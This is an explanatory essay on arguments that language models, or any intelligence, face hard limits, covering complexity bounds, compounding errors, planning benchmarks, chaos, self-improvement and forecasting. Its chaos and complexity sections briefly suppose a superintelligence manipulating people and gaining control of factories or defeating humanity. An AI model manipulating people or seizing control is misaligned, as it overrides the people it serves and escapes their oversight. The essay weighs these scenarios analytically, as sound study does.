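The language models behind the proofs of 2026 write one token at a time and compute each token in a fixed number of consecutive steps. Some critics argue that such models therefore cannot solve whole classes of problems. Others argue that small errors must build up over a long answer until it is almost certainly wrong. A third argument is based on experiments in which models fail once a puzzle or a plan grows past a certain size.

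Each argument is partly true of a model that answers alone and never checks its work. The dispute is over what the arguments predict about whole systems, in which a model can write out its reasoning, run programs and correct its mistakes.

### What a single pass can compute

Nearly all language models are transformers, neural networks that process text through a fixed number of layers. Each run through the layers, called a forward pass, produces one new token. A longer text gives each layer more work to do in parallel but doesn't add layers, so the number of sequential steps in each pass stays the same.

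Theorists compare a transformer with a circuit of logic gates, whose depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of constant depth can solve when the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input. The gates may be AND, OR, NOT or MAJORITY, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the number of digits it calculates with grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. The proof replaces each layer with a small circuit. MAJORITY gates can compute attention's weighted averages at a fixed depth, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth.

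Some easy problems probably lie outside TC⁰. One likely example is tracking a ball under one of five cups through a written list of n swaps, each of two cups. A person can follow the ball from swap to swap, but a circuit of fixed depth has the same number of stages however long the list is. Deciding whether a chain of links connects two points in a network seems to be out of reach for the same reason. These lower bounds are conditional, because nobody has proved that TC⁰ is smaller than the class of problems solvable in polynomial time.

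The bound also has little bearing on lists of ordinary length. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and 20 for a million. A large model has around 100 layers, so depth alone does not rule out following a very long list in one pass.

### What written steps add

A model can also write intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token becomes part of the input to the next pass. In the cups example, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each new position depends only on the previous position and the current swap, so the model can easily compute it in one pass.

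*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much chain of thought adds to what a transformer can compute. The table combines its results for an input of n tokens with others from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
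| About n | Anything that needs one simple update per input token, such as following the ball |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that programs can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

The proof shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, an idealised computer that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The transformer writes one token for each of the machine's steps, recording the symbol written and the direction of the move. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the transformer adds up the past moves to get the position, then uses attention to find the symbol last written there. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues proved a similar result in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), where T written steps are enough to compute the output of any circuit with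 T gates.

The steps in a chain of thought have to build on one another. *Let Me Think!* (2025) describes problems for which it takes exponentially many short chains to match one long one, so voting among many quick answers is no substitute for a long chain.

These results concern what a transformer could compute with suitable weights. They do not show that training will find those weights, which is the difficulty van Rooij and colleagues' theorem concerns. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention, and they note that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably intractable in practice. For an input of 10,000 tokens, n² is 100 million tokens, far more than a model normally writes before answering. But a model connected to a computer can instead write a short program, which an ordinary processor will run at a billion steps a second.

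### From one pass to a whole agent

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) is the boldest attempt to extend the limit on one pass to agents. A transformer reading N tokens, each represented by d numbers, performs about N² × d operations in its attention step, whatever the tokens mean. The paper argues that the transformer therefore cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations. According to its theorem, if a prompt of N tokens contains a task of size n, with n smaller than N, that takes n³ steps or more, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response".

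One example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Without shortcuts, this means comparing it with about 10^17 other routes.

A model runs a new pass for every token it writes, so it can spread a task over many passes. This contradicts the requirement premise, that the model must finish the task within the computation of a single pass. Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering, escape the limit. They first argue that each pass is still bounded, but Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem shows that bounded passes add up. They also argue that the number of tokens a model may write is far too small for many complex tasks. That is correct for a model without tools, which could never write out the roughly 10^17 routes through 20 cities. But an agent can run a program that builds long routes from the best shorter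 ones, which takes about 4 × 10^8 steps, or a few seconds on a laptop. Sikka and Sikka's theorem mentions agents, but the proof never considers one that runs a program. They do grant that several models working together can achieve more than one model can.

Sikka and Sikka's formula also underestimates how much computation a model performs. They measured a small model from Meta, Llama-3.2-3B, and found that it performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. With d = 3,072 for this model, the formula gives fewer than a million, because it leaves out most of the arithmetic, which is multiplying each token's numbers by the model's three billion weights. A task of n³ steps takes only 4,913 steps when n = 17. The measurement does support their starting point, that before a model starts to write, it does the same amount of arithmetic for an easy question as for a hard one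 of the same length.

### Errors that multiply

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, began presenting the second argument in talks in 2023. Let e be the probability that any one token takes an answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent and nothing repairs them, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 100-token answer has a 37% chance of being entirely correct, which is the example in *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025). For 1,000 tokens, the chance is about one in 23,000. LeCun concluded that models that generate text one token at a time needed a major redesign, though he acknowledged that the independence of errors was a strong assumption.

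*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) found that errors did accumulate in text generated by earlier models, by comparing the number of errors with the number expected if mistakes never led to further mistakes.

*Beyond Exponential Decay* objects that the error rate varies between tokens. Grammar and context make most tokens easy to predict, so errors concentrate in a few key ones. Suppose 50 tokens in a 1,000-token answer are key tokens with an error rate of 1%, and the others have an error rate of 0.001%. The chance of a correct answer is then about 60%. That chance still falls exponentially, but with the number of key tokens rather than the length of the text.

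A model's ability to correct its errors makes a bigger difference. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) restates the compounding argument and explicitly assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption is reasonable if every token counts as part of the final product, but it is false for a model that notices a mistake in its working and redoes that part, or for an agent that runs a test and rewrites the code that failed.

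The next table shows the chance of completing 1,000 steps correctly when each attempt at a step has a 1% chance of being wrong. In the second and third rows, a check catches some errors and the model tries again, with errors independent between attempts. In the last two, the model attempts each step several times and takes the majority answer.

| Method | Chance that all 1,000 steps are right |
|---|---|
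| No correction | 0.004% |
| A check catches 90% of errors | 36% |
| A check catches 99% of errors | 90% |
| Majority of three attempts | 74% |
| Majority of five attempts | 99% |

Voting works this well only if the attempts fail independently. If the model has misunderstood the task, all five attempts may contain the same mistake.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much reliable checking can help a model. If each of the proof's 17 million lines had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and nobody corrected the errors, the chance of a flawless proof would be about 1 in 24 million. Lean rejects a faulty step, so the model can repair it before building on it.

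LeCun's arithmetic is correct, and a narrower version of his claim holds. Errors still compound when neither the model nor anyone else can tell that a step is wrong.

### Multiplication, blocks and towers

The third argument rests on experiments in *Faith and Fate* (2023). Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested models on three kinds of problem whose solutions must be built from smaller results: multiplication, logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without picking two that are next to each other. GPT-4 multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and four-digit numbers 4% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication examples. It became almost perfect on sizes it had seen but failed almost completely on larger ones. The researchers concluded that the models were matching fragments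 of calculations from their training data instead of learning the procedure. They also proved, under certain assumptions, that errors become almost inevitable as such problems grow.

These failures came from the training method rather than a lack of computation. The theorem about single passes does not explain them, because multiplication is in TC⁰. In 2024 Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained a much smaller model, GPT-2 Small, to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing any steps. They first trained it with written steps and then gradually removed the steps.

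Karthik Valmeekam, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a test of planning, in 2022. In its best-known task, a model must list the moves that turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. GPT-4 solved about 35% of 600 small problems. When the researchers replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words, which leaves the logic unchanged, it solved fewer than 5%. In 2024 OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, solved 97.8% of the original problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. On larger problems that needed 20 to 40 moves, it solved only about 24%. A conventional planning program solves the small problems in a fraction of a second.

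Kambhampati still thought language models could help with planning by suggesting plans for a separate program to check. GPT-4's score on the ordinary block problems rose to 82% within 15 rounds of this feedback. Models have also improved without a checker. In 2025 Augusto Corrêa and colleagues found that GPT-5 solved about as many standard planning problems as LAMA, an established planning program. Disguising the words in the problems still lowered GPT-5's score, though less than it had for earlier models.

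*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, attracted the most attention. The researchers compared reasoning models with versions that answer directly, such as DeepSeek's R1 with its V3, on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The direct versions did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones. Near the size at which their scores fell to zero, the reasoning models began to write less, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution method did not help much.

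A small, constant error rate would produce a collapse to zero even without a sudden loss of ability. The Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves. If a model gets 99% of moves right and never corrects itself, it solves the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, seven disks 28%, eight disks 8% and ten disks 0.003%.

Alex Lawsen replied in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Anthropic's Claude Opus wrote. He pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the Apple test have no solution, so the models were marked wrong for not solving them. He also argued that the largest towers need more text than the models could output, and that a model asked for a program that prints the moves could often write one. The first objection is decisive for those puzzles, but the output limit explains only some of the failures on towers. The models also failed with ten disks,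 which take about 10,000 tokens at ten tokens a move, well within the limits. Spanish researchers who repeated the tests later in 2025 found that models still had trouble with about eight disks, but could solve solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs of travellers.

In November 2025, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had a small OpenAI model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They asked the model for one move at a time and sampled answers for each move until one led by a set number of votes. The prompt stated the rule for choosing moves, so the model did not have to discover the method. The result still refutes the claim that a system built from an unreliable model cannot carry out a very long procedure.

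### Tasks measured in human time

A long software project keeps raising new problems, unlike a million-move puzzle, which can be repetitive. METR measures progress on such projects with its time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an agent completes in half of its attempts. The original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, and LeCun's formula leaves out this adaptation.

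In the detailed results, the errors do not look independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs of each task and gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed in all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, at most about 7% of these tasks would have produced six successes or six failures.

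If GPT-5's risk of failure per minute were constant, its horizon at 80% reliability would be 44 minutes, but METR measured 25, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. This is further evidence that some fairly short tasks defeat the model for reasons other than length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking a person two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30, but that difficulty rose steadily with length beyond half an hour.

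By early 2026 the best models were reaching the end of METR's scale, and METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November it published an update that used longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The most capable models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). The exact horizon is uncertain because most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates.

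Even within LeCun's formula, e can't be treated as constant. The best result in March 2025 was a 50% chance of finishing a task that takes a human 50 minutes, which corresponds to a 1.4% risk of fatal error for each minute of human work. A 50% chance of finishing a 40-hour task corresponds to a risk of about 0.03% per minute.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises the success rates that OpenAI published in *Research acceleration* (2026) for work its researchers had delegated to agents.

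| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

If errors simply compounded, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, and October's 46% would fall to 21%, but agents completed 35% of the longer tasks. Researchers chose which tasks to delegate, and the mix of tasks changed over the period, so the table does not isolate the effect of length or the improvement in the models.

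### What agents still get wrong

More than half of those delegated tasks still failed, and success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and it chose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

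METR's November update included a task in which models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, and models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, where every model a year earlier had been clearly below it. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees, according to Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026).

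None of these failures looks like a shortage of computation. Designing a useful evaluation does not require more consecutive steps than proving the Riemann hypothesis. But no program can check the result of any of these tasks, so developers find it harder to train models on them, and an agent gets no signal that it has gone wrong. The compounding argument still applies to these tasks, though better judgement in the models would weaken it here too.

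Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks hide how large this gap is. At 80% reliability, Naam puts the horizon for real internal work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. This is good evidence against treating a benchmark horizon as the length of job that a company can safely hand over to a model. It is weaker evidence about how task length affects reliability, because tasks that fail for other reasons can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If one task in four were impossible as described, no model could reach 80% reliability at any task length.

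## Claims that chaos and complexity cap any intelligence

Better training may fix many of the faults of language models, but some critics argue that any intelligence would face limits from chaos, from the growing amount of computation that harder problems require, or from the complexity of brains and societies. Several of these limits are real. The dispute is usually about whether limits on prediction also limit what an intelligence can achieve.

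### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that there can be little room for a superintelligence to outperform people at some tasks. One example is noughts and crosses, which people already play perfectly. Other tasks are so hard, they argue, that even an unlimited intellect would do them badly, and chaos makes many predictions this hard.

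AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, worked out an example from pinball. A ball bounces between three round disks on a frictionless table, and the player wants to keep it there as long as possible. Suppose the ball arrives a tiny distance d to one side of its intended line. On a disk of radius R, the surface at the point it hits is tilted by at least d/R (in radians) from the intended angle, and the bounce doubles that difference. After travelling a distance L to the next disk, the ball is off course by at least

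(2L/R) × d

With disks of radius 2 cm and gaps of 5 cm, the error grows at least fivefold with every bounce. An error of 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, reaches 2.4 cm after 12 bounces, which is more than the radius of a disk. Nobody can do much better by placing the ball more precisely, because quantum mechanics then makes its speed less certain. As with the double pendulum, extra precision also helps little, because a player ten thousand times less precise could still predict about six bounces.

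AI Impacts concluded that no intelligence could predict a pinball's path for more than 12 bounces, and that a player who can't predict the path can't plan to do consistently well. The first conclusion follows from the physics, but the second conflicts with the same article's account of real pinball. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic.

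### Prediction and control

Critics of the pinball argument replied that, besides forecasting, an agent can avoid situations it can't predict, as the professionals do, or correct errors while they are still small. Suppose a device could measure the ball's position after each bounce and nudge it to within 0.1 mm of the planned path. The error would grow to about 0.5 mm by the next bounce, and the device would then correct it again. The game could go on indefinitely this way without the device ever needing to predict more than one bounce ahead.

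Control theorists have proved that in simple (linear) systems where errors grow by a factor g at each step, a controller needs on average at least log₂ g bits of new information per step. For g = 5, that is about 2.3 bits per bounce. Someone planning 120 bounces from the launch alone would need about 280 bits at the start, or 84 decimal digits, which no measurement could supply.

Feedback removes the need for a long forecast only if the agent can observe the system and act on it strongly enough before the error grows too large to correct. In AI Impacts' idealised game, nothing touches the ball between the disks, so the limit on prediction is also a limit on skill. The same is true of any plan that depends on a single action with no chance to adjust. Other systems meet these conditions despite being highly unstable. In 2022, DeepMind and Swiss physicists used a neural network to hold the hot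 plasma of an experimental fusion reactor in chosen shapes by adjusting 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second.

The weather is harder to steer. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) mentions cloud seeding as a form of partial control that would need daily adjustments. Control is difficult mainly because existing methods are too weak to redirect a storm, whereas the two-week limit on forecasts comes from a lack of precision.

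Predicting 20 bounces from the launch alone would refute the claim about prediction. The claim that an agent needs long forecasts to perform well already has counterexamples, including the plasma controller and human pinball champions.

### People as chaotic systems

AI Impacts applied the same reasoning to people. Neurons can behave chaotically, with small differences growing substantially in less than a second. If that chaos affects what a person does, even a perfect copy of the brain would soon behave differently from the original, so a superintelligence could not manipulate people by testing sentences on exact simulations of them. It would also be unable to foresee that changing someone's tone of voice would start a chain of events that ends with factories under its control.

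This is a good argument against plans that must run for months without correction. It applies much less to ordinary persuasion, which doesn't require simulating anyone's neurons. In a 2025 experiment by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, GPT-4 debated people online. When it had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive in 64% of the debates that had a clear winner. A chatbot can also use each reply to adjust its approach.

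The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman made a related argument about long-term goals. They cited Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher average cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They inferred that intelligence matters less in jobs with long time horizons, and that people advised by narrow AI systems could therefore compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts doubts this, although it is sympathetic to arguments from chaos. Chief executives may owe their jobs partly to other qualities, such as charisma, and an advantage that shrinks with the time horizon can still be large. The data also cover only the human range of ability. If companies run by AI consistently outperformed companies run by people with AI advisers, that would be evidence against Barak and Edelman's argument.

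### Naam's argument from diminishing returns

In an intelligence explosion, each generation of AI systems would design a better one, faster and faster. Ramez Naam argued in 2014 that this would not happen in "the blink of an eye", because the difficulty of designing a mind probably rises faster than the intelligence of the result. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quotes his argument at length.

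One of Naam's readers put it into a spreadsheet, which can be reconstructed as follows. A designer of intelligence 1 can build a mind of intelligence 2. Building a mind of intelligence n takes n^k units of work, and a designer of intelligence I does I times as much work in the same time. The next mind therefore has intelligence

2 × I^(1/k)

| Generation | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
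| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2.52 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.36 | 2.72 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.67 | 2.79 |
| Eventual limit | none | 4 | 2.83 |

Each generation is twice as intelligent as the last if difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, but progress stalls if difficulty rises with the square or cube of intelligence. Naam concluded that runaway growth in intelligence is ruled out in almost any case where difficulty rises faster than proportionally.

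The ceiling comes from assuming that every generation starts from nothing, with the same time and the same computers. Suppose instead that each AI builds on its predecessors' work. With k = 2, reaching intelligence I takes a total of I² units of work, and the AI works at a rate proportional to I. Its intelligence then rises by the same amount every year, without limit. If the number of copies also grows in proportion to I, the growth becomes exponential. Naam acknowledged that the spreadsheet left out new hardware, which is a major omission.

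He also gave the example of an AI that is twice as intelligent as its makers but can only design a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. Gwern objected that the AI could copy itself, which would make the successor equally intelligent.

Even on the spreadsheet's assumptions, improvement stops only at 4 or 2.83 times the intelligence of the first designers, so the argument would rule out runaway improvement but not AI well above the human level. AI progress that kept accelerating with a fixed supply of computing power would count against the argument. The rapid growth of METR's time horizons doesn't settle the matter, because developers have also been using more computing power.

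### How much a small advantage is worth

Gwern reconstructed the wider argument from complexity as follows: most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, so even the best agent can solve only slightly larger problems than its rivals. Solving them brings only slightly larger rewards, which have small consequences in the long run, so AI will change little.

Gwern answered the first link by arguing that approximate solutions are usually enough, and the travelling salesman tours and protein structures described earlier support this. Against the second link, Gwern pointed to constant factors. Complexity theory ignores them by design, so two agents can face the same growth rate while one runs a thousand times faster. If the work doubles with each added item, as with the hospital rota, the faster agent can handle only ten more items. But if the work grows as the square of the problem's size, it can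 solve a problem more than 30 times as large.

The most relevant part of the reply is that a small advantage can bring large rewards. In 2016 the chess program Komodo had a rating of about 3358, and Magnus Carlsen's peak rating was 2882. The rating formula gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game against Carlsen. If every game had a winner, Komodo would win about 99.8% of five-game matches, because Carlsen would have to win at least three games to take the match. Similarly, an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can make a fortune. A rougher comparison is that a human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's, and humans have far more control over the planet than cats do, whatever the return on each extra neuron.

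Complexity theorists disagree about how much computational hardness limits AI. Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, wrote that robots would not need to solve NP problems quickly to defeat humanity, only to have better heuristics than ours. A commenter who studies complexity theory, lazygraduatestudent, agreed that AI could dominate people but thought Gwern too quick to dismiss hardness. The commenter argued that hard problems come up naturally, such as in scheduling flights or finding software bugs, and can't always be avoided or controlled. Working out who would win from a random Go position might be beyond a computer the size of a galaxy. Designing minds might also be so hard that an AI as capable as its makers would need a century to double its own ability.

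The commenter's best example was cryptography. If two people used devices that could only edit and encrypt text, even a superintelligence would have to break the cipher or get hold of a device. Gwern replied that attackers usually get hold of the device or someone's password, and that people seldom build anything so simple. Both points are sound, since a good cipher blocks one route to a goal but an agent may still reach it by another. The example also depends on the cipher being hard to break, and in 2026 unreleased AI models found weaknesses in some cryptography in use.

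A later essay, *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI*, calls complexity a "soft limit", and its author mostly agrees with Gwern. Its examples include arranging wedding seating, packing a suitcase and planning errands, for which people seldom need the best possible answer.

The argument from complexity still shows that no agent will be able to do everything. But this limits an agent's power only when a goal cannot be reached without an exact answer to a hard problem.

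### Minds that no computer can model

Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, deny that machines will even match people. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The only way to build artificial general intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
2. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
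4. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
5. Therefore artificial general intelligence is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith add that engineers will never build a machine with even the general intelligence of a crow, and they compare the goal to building a perpetual motion machine. Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept the same core argument in a second edition.

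Smith's colleague William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objected to most of these steps. Landgrebe and Smith say they mean impossibility in the strict sense, as in Turing's result that no program can decide whether any given program stops. But Turing proved his result by deriving a contradiction, and they offer no such proof. Their evidence is that current methods fail and that eminent physicists saw no way forward, which supports only the weaker claim that nobody yet knows how to build the models.

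Rapaport also denied that AI needs an emulation. A program can produce the same results as a person by different means, just as aircraft fly without feathers. AI doesn't need a perfect model either. A balloonist can ignore the motion of individual gas atoms, and people drive cars, imperfectly, in a world they can't fully predict. If incomplete models are good enough for people, Landgrebe and Smith need a further reason to conclude that such models wouldn't be good enough for machines.

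The book does make a testable claim. Landgrebe and Smith wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. ChatGPT appeared the same year as the book. In a 2025 test by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a particular character. A five-minute test doesn't show that a model can handle any conversation, and Landgrebe and Smith can reply that fluent text falls short of mastering language. But they regard mastery of language as sufficient for general intelligence, so by their own standard this progress counts for more than another victory at a board game.

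One of their technical reasons has also become weaker. They describe complex systems as non-Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends on more than the last step or two. Simple statistical models can't handle this, but a language model bases each word on all the preceding text it can hold, which may run to hundreds of pages. The atmosphere is turbulent and therefore complex in their sense, yet neural networks forecast it usefully for about ten days.

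The premise that nobody can predict a complex system exactly may well be true, and it limits how well anyone could copy a particular person's mind. But the first premise, that general intelligence requires such a copy, fails to support the conclusion. A machine that could do the full range of human cognitive work without modelling a brain would refute it. Current systems don't yet do that, but the best models can finish software tasks that take a person about a week, without modelling a brain.

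### Computational irreducibility

Some systems can be predicted only by working through every step, even by someone who knows the rules and the starting state exactly. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, calls this computational irreducibility. In *Can AI Solve Science?* (2024), he concluded that it makes the answer to the title question "inevitably and firmly no".

His favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and that all change at once according to a fixed rule. Under rule 30, a cell becomes 1 if either its left neighbour is 1, or at least one of the cell itself and its right neighbour is 1, but not both of these conditions hold. A single 1 grows as follows:

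- 1
- 111
- 11001
- 1101111

The pattern soon looks random, and Wolfram believes that the only way to find the millionth row is to compute the rows before it. He also trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton and tested whether it could continue new ones. It did well where the pattern was simple but produced only a rough likeness where the pattern was complicated.

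That experiment shows the limits of one small network that had to guess the outcome. A program that applied the rule to 64 cells for 64 steps would get the exact result in 4,096 simple updates, and an AI agent can write such a program. Irreducibility becomes an obstacle when the system performs more steps than the agent's computers can. Wolfram wrote that future advances might change his conclusions about what AI can do.

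He also accepts that every irreducible system has "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that take little work to predict, and that science operates in these. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, looked for such aspects in the 256 simplest cellular automata. They grouped cells into blocks and searched for a new rule that would predict the blocks without tracking every cell. Rule 146, for example, makes patterns that look random. But if a block of three cells counts as 1 only when all three are 1, a block stays 1 only if it and both neighbouring blocks are 1. Anyone can then predict, without simulating the cells, that a run of seven blocks that are all 1 will shrink to five, three and one, then vanish.

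Israeli and Goldenfeld found a block description for 240 of the 256 rules, but not for the other 16, which included rule 30. The figure of 240 overstates the case for optimism, because many of those rules were already simple, and a block description need not be easier to predict than the original. They could simplify rule 110, the only rule they knew to be provably irreducible, to something predictable, but only in a trivial way that relied on the pattern 01010 never reappearing after the start.

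Whether irreducibility matters in science therefore depends on which questions people need answered. *Prediction* (2010) describes the roughly 10^25 air molecules in an office, each of which becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, though a thermostat still keeps the room at 20°C. Similarly, AlphaFold predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds, and AI weather models run at least 10,000 times faster than the step-by-step simulations they replace.

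Wolfram's claim is a limit on predicting particular features of particular systems. Finding shortcuts for all questions about a provably irreducible system is mathematically impossible. His broader expectation, that irreducibility will keep AI from answering much of what scientists want to know, would be wrong if AI kept finding usable shortcuts for the problems they care about most.

### Forecasting human affairs

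Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more modest and testable claim in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams using simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. In their view, most of the remaining error comes from chance, and good forecasters are already close to the limit of possible accuracy. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

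Some evidence from social science supports these claims. In a contest with results published in 2020, 160 teams used nearly 13,000 facts collected since birth to predict how children in American families were doing at age 15. The best entries explained only about a fifth of the variation in school grades, and barely beat a simple formula that used four facts. But predictions can also be poor because the data left out important factors, in which case better data would make better predictions possible.

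Researchers usually grade forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Suppose an event has a 70% chance. A forecaster who knows this averages 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 on such questions, and no intelligence can do better without more information. A forecaster who says 60% averages 0.22.

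ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and language models to predict future events. Lower scores are better. In October 2025 its superforecasters, people with an outstanding forecasting record, scored 0.081. The best language model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, and models had already overtaken the general public. A straight-line projection had models matching the superforecasters in late 2026. On the forecasting site Metaculus, ten professional forecasters clearly beat the best AI systems in a spring 2025 comparison. In separate Metaculus tournaments that year, an AI system from the British company Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the summer and fourth in the autumn.

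Narayanan and Kapoor's claim held in these comparisons, though AI was closing the gap. A clear and lasting AI lead over expert teams would refute the claim, but merely matching the best people would not, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI and people to reach the same limit. Establishing such a lead could take a long time. In the example above, the two forecasters would have to answer about 340 questions before the difference of 0.01 could be distinguished from luck.

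The same example shows why a low limit on accuracy need not mean a low limit on profit. If a betting market puts the chance of an event at 60%, someone who knows it is 70% can pay 60 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens, and earn 17% on average. It may also be possible to influence the event. A campaign that can move votes has less need to forecast the election, and Narayanan and Kapoor accordingly treat an AI system's power, meaning its ability to change its surroundings, as separate from its intelligence.
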